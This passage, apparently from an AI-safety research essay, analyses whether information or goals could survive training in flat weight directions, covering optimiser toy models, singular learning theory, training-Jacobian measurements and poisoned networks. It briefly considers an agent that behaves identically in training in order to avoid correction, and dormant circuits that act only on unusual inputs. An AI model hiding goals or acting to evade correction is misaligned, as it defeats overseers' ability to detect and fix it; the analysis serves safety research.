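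Adam can nevertheless move weights along an exactly flat direction when that direction is a combination of several weights. Take a model with the output w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and a single training input, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 2, with the correct answer −1. The slope for w₃ is always twice the slope for w₂, so gradient descent never changes the combination 2w₂ − w₃. Adam rescales the two slopes separately and moves both weights by the same amount. From starting values of 0 and 5, the two methods end as follows:

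| | w₂ | w₃ | 2w₂ − w₃ | Output on the training input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Gradient descent | −2.2 | 0.6 | −5 | −1 |
| Adam | −3.67 | 1.33 | −8.67 | −1 |

The movement along the flat direction is a side effect of fitting the training example, and it stops when the error reaches zero. It doesn't correct the value of 2w₂ − w₃, since no training example determines what that value should be. The result also still depends on the starting values. If both weights started at zero, Adam would end with both at −0.33. So Adam may change a combination of weights that gradient descent would preserve exactly, but the change doesn't necessarily remove what the combination encoded.

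### How rarely a behaviour can be used

A behaviour that training occasionally rewards has some support from the gradient, which competes with weight decay. For plain SGD, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty of ½λw² to the loss, known as an L2 penalty. Suppose the data prefer the value w* and the curvature around it is h. The total is then

½h(w − w*)² + ½λw²

Its slope is h(w − w*) + λw, which is zero at

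w = w* × h/(h + λ)

The weight keeps half of its preferred value when h equals λ, and 90% when h is nine times λ.

In the rare-input example, the curvature along w₃ was p, the input's share of the data. Now suppose the correct answer on that input is 5, so the data push w₃ toward 5 instead of zero. With a weight decay of 0.1, w₃ settles at 2.5 if the input makes up a tenth of the training data, but at about 0.05 if it is one example in a thousand. With a weaker decay of 0.0001, w₃ still settles at 2.5 when the input is one example in ten thousand. If the feature is ten times as strong, the input can be a hundred times rarer and w₃ will keep the same fraction of the value it would have without decay.

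AdamW can sustain much rarer behaviour. Suppose a weight gets a gradient only when a particular input appears, and hundreds of steps pass between appearances. Between appearances, v fades almost to zero, so the next gradient is large relative to it. With the momentum settings in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, each appearance moves the weight by about 5.8η in total, however many other examples share the batch. Weight decay removes about ηλw per step, so the updates balance the decay when the input appears every 5.8/(λw) steps. For a weight of 0.05 and a decay of 0.1, that is once in about 1,200 steps, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens with batches of 2.1 million tokens.

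This is a best case. In a real network, other inputs usually use the same weight, and their gradients keep v large, which weakens the effect of the rare input. The result also depends on ε. A single token's gradient in such a batch may be below one millionth, which is well above the ε of 10⁻⁸ in the *Index SLM Technical Report* but below the 10⁻⁵ in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. With the larger ε, each appearance would move the weight about a hundred times less.

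Memorised text in language models is a real example of rarely used information that persists. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They estimated how updates from other data and from weight decay changed the loss on sampled passages.

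Updates from other data and from weight decay both tended to erode memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, so these passages seem to need repetition to survive. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, other data had close to zero effect on average for most of training, as did weight decay in the second half. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the memories of these rarer passages lie in directions roughly perpendicular to the other updates. These memories also affect outputs, because the right prompt still retrieves the text.

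The finding supports the idea that little-used information can persist and still have an effect, at least for text. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers selected passages that the finished model remembered, and other data also had little effect on passages the model had not memorised. The method simulated a single update at each checkpoint, without momentum, and an average near zero can hide effects that cancel. The erosion was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favoured memorised text on average.

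### Noise from small batches

Noise moves a weight only if individual examples have a gradient for it. The unused weight w₃ has none, so noise cannot move it.

A direction can also be flat because the slopes from different examples cancel. If half the examples have a slope of +σ and the other half −σ, the average is zero but a single example still moves the weight. After t steps with one example each, the weight has typically wandered a distance of

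ησ√t

With σ = 1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, this is about 0.09 after 100,000 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.00003 after 1,000 steps.

In a linear model with squared error, slopes cannot cancel like this along an entire direction. Each example's curvature is the square of an input value and can't be negative, so if the average is zero, the loss is flat on every example. A deep network can have positive curvature on one example and negative curvature on another, so cancellation is possible.

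Weight decay limits how far the weights wander. For plain SGD, their typical distance from zero settles at about σ√(η/2λ), or 0.04 with σ = 1, a learning rate η of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay λ of 0.1. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) finds the same pattern in a simplified model of AdamW, where the influence of the initial weights dies away while the variance from noisy updates builds up to a fixed level. Along such directions, training gradually replaces the original contents with noise.

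Noise can also push weights steadily in one direction along a curved valley of equally good solutions. Take the model f = abx with x = 1, where the correct answer at each step is 1 plus a random error of +1 or −1. All settings with ab = 1 have the same average loss, including a = 2, b = 0.5 and a = 1, b = 1. Each finite step shrinks the imbalance a² − b² by a fraction η²G², where η is the learning rate and G is the model's prediction error. Without noise, this fraction falls to zero once the model fits its data. The random errors keep G² near 1, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the imbalance halves about every 7,000 steps, and a and b approach equality. The curvature across the valley, a² + b², falls from 4.25 at a = 2, b = 0.5 towards 2, the lowest value along the valley.

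The same drift happens more generally because noise shakes the weights from side to side. The shaking raises the average loss more where the valley is narrow, which pushes the weights slightly towards wider parts. Theorists including Guy Blanc, Zhiyuan Li and Alex Damian have proved general versions of this result for networks trained on labels with random errors. The drift is very slow at low learning rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, halving the imbalance in the example would take about 700 billion steps of plain SGD.

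There is evidence of a similar effect in language models. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 170 million weights on batches of either 0.49 or 7.8 million tokens. The smaller batches, whose gradients are noisier, led to wider basins later in training. The researchers measured width by moving all the weights in a random direction, so the experiment doesn't show what happened along any particular flat direction. A wider basin also doesn't necessarily make a learned goal more likely to survive, because the drift depends on curvature over the training data, which may have nothing to do with behaviour on other inputs.

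### Slow channels and changing curvature

A region that looks flat may slope very slightly for a long way. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found such regions, which they call channels, in small networks trained to fit mathematical functions. Along a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become increasingly alike while their outgoing weights grow towards plus and minus infinity. The loss falls so slowly that, without careful inspection, the network seems to have reached a flat minimum.

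The weights in these channels can change a lot while the function barely changes. Suppose two neurons' incoming weights differ by 0.02 and their outgoing weights are near +50 and −50. Halving the difference and doubling the outgoing weights gives almost the same combined output, because the pair still approximates the slope of a single neuron's response. Gradient flow, SGD and Adam all reached such channels with substantial probability from ordinary random starting points. Weight decay would resist the growth of the outgoing weights, so the channels may be less extreme in language models that use it.

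Curvature also changes during training. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest curvatures in their language models started high and fell sharply in early pre-training. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe a similar early fall followed by a long rise, which they traced in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion weights. Instead of computing the Hessian, they found the smallest step along the current update that raised the loss. A smaller step indicates higher curvature.

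These measurements mostly reflect the steepest directions, so they do not track what flat directions contain. They matter for flat directions mainly because the steepest curvature limits the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues also found that sharpness changes with the learning-rate schedule, rising again when the learning rate falls near the end of training.

Kalra and colleagues measured how far a model could move along a fine-tuning update before its pre-training loss rose. Adding more pre-training data to the fine-tuning mixture let the model take larger steps without leaving the region of low pre-training loss. The model did better on a test of school mathematics when it left that region, but worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The developers' choice of data and learning rate therefore partly determines how much the pre-training landscape still constrains the weights after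 fine-tuning.

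## What singular learning theory says about storing information in flat directions

The calculations so far followed one network from one starting point. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, considers all the weight settings that fit the data and how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies. A solution with many flat directions occupies more of it. In this theory, extra structure in a network therefore carries a penalty that depends on whether the training data constrain that structure.

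### Probability and volume

A Bayesian learner does not move a single set of weights downhill. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every region of weight space before any data arrive. Each training example then raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

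prior(w) × e^(−nL(w))

This updated distribution is the posterior. L is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This is also the usual loss for language models. If two settings are equally probable under the prior and one has a loss 0.001 lower, that one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other after 10,000 examples.

A region of weight space can hold much of the posterior because its lowest loss is very low, or because it contains a great many settings that are nearly as good. To measure the number of good settings, choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. In a model with d weights where every change to the weights changes the predictions, the loss is bowl-shaped and V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2). Neural networks have flat directions,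 so the volume shrinks more slowly. Watanabe found the general law, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted to the neighbourhood of a single trained network:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, specifying the weights takes about λ more bits for each halving of the tolerance. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution.

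### Three small examples

For a model with two weights, each between −1 and 1, the table gives the share of the square of possible weight values where the loss is below ε.

| Loss | λ | m | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% |

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so making the tolerance ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is w₁² alone, they form a strip of width 2√ε, which becomes only ten times narrower. Each weight that enters the loss as a separate square adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ, and a weight that the loss ignores adds nothing. Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, explains in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*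 that a ten-weight model whose loss is a sum of only eight squares has a learning coefficient of 4.

The loss w₁²w₂² is the squared error of the earlier model f = abx when x is 1 and the correct answer is 0. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The area within the tolerance is

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The square root gives λ = ½, and the logarithm, which comes from the region around the centre of the cross, gives a multiplicity of 2.

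The Hessian doesn't capture this, because every second derivative at the centre of the cross is zero, just as it would be if the loss didn't depend on either weight and λ were 0. Either weight can move alone without changing the loss, but moving both to 0.5 raises it to 0.0625. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) only where the loss is locally a sum of squares. Elsewhere, half the rank is only a lower bound. Lau and colleagues illustrate the general case with w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is ¼.

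### The price of constrained weights

With n examples, most of the posterior near a minimum lies at settings whose loss exceeds the lowest value by an amount of the order of 1/n. The volume of those settings is roughly n^(−λ). Combining this with the loss itself and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a region:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives a more exact version of the formula, which subtracts (m − 1) log log n. For the cross, this lowers the free energy by about 2.6 at a million examples, so λ usually matters more.

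Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an extra structure with ten weights, and the training loss rises with the square of the change in each weight separately. The structure raises λ by 5. At a million examples log n is 13.8, so the structure adds about 69 nats to the free energy (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). If the structure didn't lower the loss, the region without it would be about 10³⁰ times as probable. To offset this, the structure must lower the loss by about 7 × 10⁻⁵ nats per example.

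The reduction in loss can come from a small part of the data. If the structure improves the loss by 1 nat each time it is used, 69 uses in a million examples are enough to offset the penalty. At a trillion examples the penalty only doubles, to 138 nats, so 138 uses are enough. The Bayesian penalty for a small, rarely used structure is therefore low, although both figures would be 100,000 times higher for a structure with a million constrained weights.

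The posterior can also switch suddenly from one network to the other as data accumulate. If the ten-weight structure saves 10⁻⁴ nats per example, the posterior favours the network without it until about 670,000 examples and the network with it afterwards. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) describe the same competition between small programs, where a wrong but degenerate solution can have most of the posterior probability until enough data arrive. They also warn that the terms missing from the formula may matter a good deal at realistic sizes.

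This rule would apply to a goal that affected predictions during training. The goal could last as long as it lowered the loss enough to outweigh the complexity it added, but new training data on which it raised the loss would shift the balance against it.

### Structure that the data do not constrain

In the earlier three-weight model, the training data constrained w₁ and w₂ but never used w₃. The model's learning coefficient is 1 whatever value w₃ has, and it would still be 1 with a million more unused weights. The free energy formula therefore adds no penalty for unused structure, however complex that structure is.

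A dormant circuit must stay dormant on the training inputs, but specifying this can take little information. The ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1.5 was silent in training, and any threshold above 1 would have kept it silent. If the prior is uniform over thresholds between 0 and 2, half the range qualifies, so keeping the neuron silent takes one bit of information no matter how many training examples there are.

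A circuit that would interfere with the training answers carries a slightly larger penalty, because something must suppress it. Suppose the circuit has ten weights, its output is multiplied by a gate weight a, and the loss grows as a² times the sum of the ten squared weights. At a million examples, closing the gate constrains one weight and carries a penalty of 6.9 nats, while shrinking all ten weights to zero carries a penalty of 69. Almost all the posterior therefore lies where the gate is nearly closed and the ten weights are not shrunk but otherwise arbitrary. In this example, the theory predicts that learning will switch off an unwanted circuit more often than it erases it.

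The word "arbitrary" matters, however, because the posterior for weights that the data do not constrain is the same as the prior. If w₃ was equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10 before training, it still is after a million examples, and has only a one-in-twenty chance of lying between 4.5 and 5.5. Suppose a dormant circuit does something in particular only when each of ten unconstrained weights lies in a particular tenth of its range. The probability of that happening by chance is one in 10¹⁰, a negative log probability of 23 nats.

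This penalty doesn't appear in λ because it stays the same as n grows. Ten constrained weights carry a larger penalty at a million examples, but they can offset it by lowering the loss. The circuit never improves a prediction, so no amount of training data can offset its 23 nats.

Degeneracy therefore lets a network keep dormant structure with little penalty, but it also makes any particular content unlikely. Which matters more depends on what counts as goal-relevant information. If any effect on some unusual input counts, such information is almost certainly present, because a random w₃ is almost never exactly zero. A usable representation of an aim is much less likely. A network with ten billion weights contains a billion separate groups of ten, so an accident with a one-in-10¹⁰ chance per group has about a 10% chance of happening somewhere, if every group has suitable connections. For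 a circuit that needs a hundred weights set equally precisely, the chance per group is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and no realistic network has enough groups to make that accident likely.

*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes a similar count for computer programs. A program of 1,000 bits can be followed by roughly 1,000 bits of code that never runs, so nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of twice the length produce the same output. If every program up to some maximum length is equally likely, this padding gives short solutions an enormous advantage. Only one of those padded versions contains a specific message in its dead code. Commenters objected that the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of weighting programs, already halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so all the padded versions together add little. That objection is weaker for a neural network, which has a fixed number of weights, so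 unused weights add no length.

Unlike dead code, a dormant circuit may run on some other input. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, extends the volume calculation to cover this. He measures, in bits, the share of the prior taken up by settings that agree closely with a chosen network on every possible input, rather than by settings that do well on average over the training data. In the three-weight model, matching an output of 5 on the input (0, 0, 1) to within 0.1 requires w₃ to lie in a hundredth of its range. This adds 6.6 bits, whereas fitting the training data required none for w₃.

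Bushnaq proves that the number of these bits limits a Bayesian learner's error, even on inputs unlike those it has seen. Over any sequence of examples, the learner's total error exceeds the chosen network's by at most that number, plus a small allowance per example for the tolerance. But the bound applies to a learner that averages over all weight settings and updates whenever it sees a correct answer. A deployed network has one fixed value of w₃, and if that value causes harm on (0, 0, 1), it causes the same harm every time that input appears.

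### Encodings that tolerate errors

The chance of one in 10¹⁰ is for the case where each weight has to lie within a tenth of its range. If half the range were good enough, the chance would be one in 1,024. Content is much more likely to occur by accident if it tolerates errors in the weights that encode it, even if the number of weights is the same.

In the essay *Simple versus short*, Murfet makes a general version of this argument against the common idea that Bayesian learning simply prefers short descriptions. He considers a universal machine that reads a program's code from a tape and misreads a given symbol with small probability δ. If one misreading can make the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to δ. The loss behaves like the square of that probability, so the symbol contributes δ² to the loss and adds ½ to the learning coefficient, as an ordinary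 constrained weight does. If the program recovers from any single misreading of the symbol but two can make the answer wrong, the loss behaves like δ⁴ and the symbol adds only ¼. For the general case, the essay proves a looser bound, that a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program tolerates s misreadings of it.

A program can gain this tolerance by running its calculation several times and taking a majority vote. As Murfet told Filan, "short is not necessarily better, degenerate is better," and the posterior can give such a program more weight than a fragile one with the same predictions, even though it is slower and may be longer.

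Murfet and Troiani give the full argument. They show that two programs can give identical answers on every input in the data but have different learning coefficients. The programs may still disagree on other inputs. A Bayesian learner could therefore favour one of two networks that behave the same in training because of how each produces that behaviour internally. In principle, the two networks could be an agent that goes to corner A because it wants to and one that goes there to avoid correction. The theory does not specify which of them would have the lower coefficient.

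Redundancy could protect a goal that training uses, since damage to one copy would leave the others working. But training on the data doesn't favour backup copies of a dormant circuit, because its fragility doesn't raise the loss on any training example. Tolerance to parameter changes helps such a circuit only by making it more likely to arise by chance, since more parameter settings would produce it. We don't know whether training neural networks favours error correction at all. Murfet's one suggestive example is the "backup heads" of language models, which are attention components that take over when researchers disable another one.

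### Measuring changes in behaviour instead of loss

Two networks can be equivalent under the learning coefficient even when they behave differently on the training data. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.1 on one of two training examples and right on the other. A second model with these errors swapped has the same average loss but gives a different answer to each example. Trained networks rarely reach the lowest possible loss, so it is usually possible to trade error on one example for error on another in this way.

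*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a "behavioural loss" that rules them out. This loss is the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the original network's outputs and its outputs with altered weights. For the two models with exchanged errors, it is 0.01. It reaches zero only when the outputs agree on every training input, so the learning coefficient for the behavioural loss is at least as high as the ordinary one. The original weights are always a minimum of the behavioural loss, even if developers stopped training early.

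The paper also defines a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance ε, as the rate at which log V changes with log ε at that point. It does not take the limit as ε goes to zero, where even the tiniest influence on the loss counts as a full constraint. Its example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, where both terms equal 0.0001 at w = 0.1. For tolerances well above 0.0001, the quartic term dominates and the coefficient is ¼, while well below it the quadratic term dominates and the coefficient is ½. Twice the coefficient of the behavioural loss gives an "effective parameter count", an estimate of how many weights the network's behaviour depends on at that tolerance.

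This version suits behaviour that is rarely needed during training. Suppose w₃ is 5 and the input that uses it makes up one in a million training examples. Moving w₃ to 0 changes the behavioural loss by only 0.000025, so at a tolerance of 0.001 every value between −10 and 10 counts as the same behaviour. At a tolerance of 0.000001, w₃ must lie between 4 and 6. Whether the weight counts as free or constrained therefore depends on the tolerance, and the paper leaves open how to choose it. One suggestion is to set the tolerance by how much networks differ when they learn the same task from different random starts, but that could hide a behaviour that matters greatly on a few inputs.

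A weight that no training input uses stays invisible at every tolerance, because the behavioural loss compares outputs only on the training data.

### Bayesian sampling and gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks with gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) acknowledges that the results are exact only for Bayesian learning, but argues that gradient descent is closer to it than it looks, because Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Proof idea* likewise treats stochastic gradient descent as a substitute for Bayesian learning that takes less compute. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the theory's connection to the stages of ordinary training conjectural. According to *Simple versus short*, the connection is hard to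 establish because the probability that gradient descent ends at a given setting of the weights depends on every path that leads there from the initial weights, and no counterpart of the free energy formula exists for that probability.

The approximation is worst in flat directions. Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw networks from a posterior, takes gradient steps and adds random noise to every weight at each step. The unused weight w₃ has zero gradient, so gradient descent without noise leaves it at its starting value of 5 indefinitely. In Langevin sampling, the noise moves w₃ and no gradient pulls it back. If the noise has a variance of 10⁻⁵ per step, w₃ typically moves by 0.3 in 10,000 steps and by 10 in ten million. Over a long enough run, it covers its whole range evenly, and its value no longer depends on where it started.

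Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling give the same distribution for w₃ if its initial values are drawn from the prior, because gradient descent preserves the spread of those values across training runs. The one-in-10¹⁰ estimate is then reasonable for gradient descent too, but it doesn't apply to a weight that earlier training has set. If pre-training included (0, 0, 1) with the answer 5, it would have set w₃ to 5, and fine-tuning on other inputs would preserve that value. A Bayesian learner would also keep w₃ near 5 if it counted the pre-training examples along with the new ones, but not if it used only the new ones.

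Researchers often keep the sampler close to the network they are studying. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a prior centred on the trained weights, which pulls every weight back towards the value it had after training. With a pull of strength 100 in the formula that Lau and colleagues use, w₃ would stay within a few tenths of 5 however long the sampler ran. This lets researchers measure the volume around one particular network, but because the pull holds the weights in place, the procedure cannot show whether training would erase what the network has stored.

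Noise brings real training somewhat closer to Bayesian sampling. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that, at small learning rates, Langevin noise pulls weights along the set of best solutions towards its more degenerate parts, and the pull grows very strong near them. On the cross w₁²w₂², for example, each arm widens towards the centre, so noise would push the weights there. The proof does not cover networks with ReLU neurons, whose outputs have kinks. It also assumes that noise reaches every weight, whereas small-batch noise never moves an unused weight such as w₃.

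## Measurements on small networks

The toy models show that training can leave a weight such as w₃ exactly where it started, but they don't show how much of a real network behaves the same way. Belrose and Scherlis measured this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their experiment is close to a direct test of the question, because they checked both whether a weight setting survives training and whether it affects what the network does.

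### How initial differences pass through training

Training a network twice in exactly the same way, but with one initial weight changed very slightly the second time, usually gives different final weights. The training Jacobian is the matrix of the rates at which each final weight changes with each initial weight. In the three-weight model, an initial difference of 1 in w₁ or w₂ shrinks to about 0.006 after 100 steps, while a difference of 1 in w₃ does not shrink.

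In a larger network, changing one initial weight usually changes many final weights. A singular value decomposition separates these effects by finding perpendicular directions in the initial weights and matching each with a direction in the final weights. Each pair's singular value is the factor by which training stretches or shrinks a small change along the initial direction. If the singular value is 1 and the two directions are the same, training preserves the change.

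Belrose and Scherlis used a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 4,810 weights in total. They trained it for 25 passes through a set of small digit images, using SGD with momentum, until the training loss was close to zero. They then differentiated through the whole run to get the Jacobian. Most of the singular values fall into three groups:

| Group | Number of directions | What training does to an initial difference | Effect on predictions for test images |
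|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | about 500 | Magnifies it | Noticeable |
| Bulk | about 3,000 | Leaves it almost unchanged | Almost none |
| Stable | about 750 | Shrinks it | Noticeable |

The bulk makes up nearly two-thirds of the network's weight space. Its initial and final directions are nearly identical, so a difference between two runs' weights along the bulk keeps its direction as well as its size. Belrose and Scherlis also measured how far the weights moved and found that they changed little along the bulk. A singular value of 1 doesn't show this on its own, because two runs could stay the same distance apart while both moved.

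The Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, so the researchers also made large changes to the initial weights and retrained the network each time. They shifted the weights by up to 1,000 along a typical bulk direction, though the whole weight vector of a network this size has a length of only about 10 under common initialization schemes. The final weights shifted by almost exactly the same distance along that direction and hardly changed in any other. Along the direction that training magnified most, the Jacobian's prediction failed at a distance somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

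Weight decay would have shrunk the bulk differences along with the weights, so singular values this close to 1 mean that weight decay had almost no effect on the run. The experiment therefore shows what the gradient alone leaves in place. These conditions are closer to fine-tuning than to a long pre-training run.

### Which inputs reveal the bulk

To test whether the bulk affects behaviour, Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained network's weights by a distance of 1 along each direction in turn. They compared its predictions before and after each shift using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

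Shifting the weights along the bulk directions barely changed the network's predictions on ordinary test digits. On images of white noise, it changed them about as much as shifts along the chaotic and stable directions did, and it also had a substantial effect on brightness-inverted digits. So in real networks, as in toy models, a weight setting can go through training almost unchanged and have no visible effect on familiar inputs, yet still alter the response to unfamiliar ones.

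However, these changes were made along mathematically chosen directions, and nothing suggests that the bulk contained anything organised. White noise contains no digit, so the network can only guess, and a different guess means nothing in particular. White noise and inverted digits are also very far from the training data. A deployed system is more likely to meet inputs that are only somewhat unusual, such as digits in odd handwriting, and the experiment does not show how strongly the bulk affects those.

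Part of the bulk comes from blank pixels. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that several pixels are blank in all of their held-out digit images, so the weights attached to those pixels have no effect. Each blank pixel is a real example of the unused feature x₃ and frees 64 weights in this network, one for each hidden neuron. Several such pixels would account for a few hundred directions. The rest may come from pixels that vary together, since each fixed linear relation between the pixels also frees 64 directions.

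Most of the bulk is probably not exactly flat. Before training, the researchers looked for directions that had practically no effect on the network's outputs for the test digits, and found a distinct cluster of about 600. These overlap strongly with the bulk, but the bulk has about five times as many directions. The other bulk directions must therefore have had some effect on the outputs before training, but too little for 25 passes of training to act on. Longer training might erode some of them, although the gradient fades as the training loss approaches zero.

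### The data determine the bulk

Two networks that start from different random weights have similar bulks. Belrose and Scherlis measured the angles between the two sets of directions and found much more overlap than chance would produce. They found the same when they kept the initial weights but shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled a 7. The bulk hardly depends on which labels the network learns to give the images.

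The number of singular values close to 1 depends heavily on the training images. A network trained on white noise had very few. Digit images are regular enough to leave many combinations of weights unused, whereas the pixels of white noise vary independently and use nearly every combination. If developers added very different inputs to the training data, previously safe directions would start to receive a gradient, as w₃ did once its input appeared in training.

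The experiment also restricted training to particular directions. SGD made no progress when the weights could move only along the bulk, but the network learned essentially as well as it did without restrictions when they could move only along the other directions. Moving along the bulk therefore doesn't help the network learn the digits, as one would expect if it has no effect on the predictions for them.

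In a partial replication, Belrose and Scherlis trained a slightly modernised version of the classic image classifier LeNet-5, with 61,706 weights, on MNIST. They made three passes over the data, using Adam and no regularisation, and therefore no weight decay. Most of the singular values were again very close to 1. The Jacobian had over 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days, so they did not obtain the matching directions. The result therefore shows that most differences kept their size, but not that they kept their direction or affected any output.

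The main obstacle to repeating the measurement on a language model is the amount of computation it requires. The Jacobian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. Belrose and Scherlis suggest randomised methods, which would sample the matrix instead of computing all of it.

### The dispute over a "tiny subspace"

Researchers also use the word "bulk" for the large group of near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. These correspond to directions with low curvature at one moment of training, and networks do a good deal of learning along those directions.

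*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few most sharply curved directions. The number of these directions is about the number of classes in the data, which is ten for digits, and they change little over hundreds of steps. The paper suggested that learning might happen mostly within them. If that were right, training would leave nearly all low-curvature directions untouched, and a great deal of information could survive there.

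In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) kept only the part of each update that lay in the sharply curved directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, the network trained as well as usual. They call the gradient's alignment with these directions "spurious", and observed similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimisers.

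A gradient can point mostly along one direction while the weights make net progress along another. Suppose the slope along a steep direction alternates between +1 and −1 because the weights are bouncing across a narrow valley, and the slope along a nearly flat direction is always 0.01. The steep direction accounts for 99.99% of the squared gradient at every step. After 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, however, the weights have moved 0.1 along the nearly flat direction and made no net progress along the steep one.

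Later experiments gave consistent results. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also found that networks can learn without updates in the steepest directions, although such training often became unstable at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) separately rescaled the parts of the update in steep and low-curvature directions. The size of the steep part mostly affected training stability, and the size of the low-curvature part mostly affected how fast the loss fell.

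Training works when confined to the Hessian's bulk but fails when confined to the Jacobian's bulk. These results are compatible because the Hessian's bulk is larger. In a ten-class network with 4,810 weights, excluding ten steep directions leaves 4,800 in the Hessian's bulk, but training leaves only about 3,000 directions unchanged. The other 1,800 or so can have low curvature at a given moment and still account for most of the learning. A low Hessian eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence that training will leave the weights unchanged along that direction. The training Jacobian is a better guide because it covers the whole run.

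### Estimating the volume around a network

The Jacobian describes directions one at a time. Other experiments measure a network's local volume, the size of the region in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They estimate this volume at a chosen tolerance for changes in behaviour, whereas the learning coefficient describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and, in each of many random directions, search for the distance at which the predictions differ from the original ones by 0.01 nats of KL divergence. For a network with n weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of the distance raised to the power n.

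That power makes the average very hard to estimate. With 4,810 weights, a distance that is 1% longer counts about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much. The few directions with the longest distances dominate the average, and random sampling nearly always misses them, so the estimate is usually far too low. It is very unlikely to be much too high, because the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m or more is at most one in 10^m.

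To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and then correct for the uneven sampling. They estimate curvature roughly from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps for each weight. Sampling this way gave clearly larger, and so more accurate, estimates. They were surprised that sampling according to the full Hessian hardly helped in their smallest network.

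Exactly flat directions make the volume infinite. For example, the weights attached to a blank pixel can change by any amount without affecting the predictions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each region by the probability distribution used to initialize the network. The local volume is then the probability that randomly chosen initial weights would already behave like the trained network.

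The paper estimates this chance at about one in 10^360,000,000 for a Pythia language model with 31 million weights. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store one. Either the estimate is much too low or training moved many weights well outside their usual starting range. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown how far its estimates are from the true volumes, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the individual estimates.

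### Networks trained to behave badly

Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One copy's training loss had an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set. Both copies reached a low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned copy did worse on new images.

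The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than the other network. Its volume was larger for much of training, because the extra term held back its learning and volume tends to fall as a network learns. It dropped below the other network's volume at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison images diverged sharply.

Scherlis and Belrose saw the difference even without the poison set, on both held-out images and ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. Shifting the weights disturbed normal predictions more easily in the poisoned network than in the other, which suggests that the weights behind its bad behaviour also contributed to its good behaviour.

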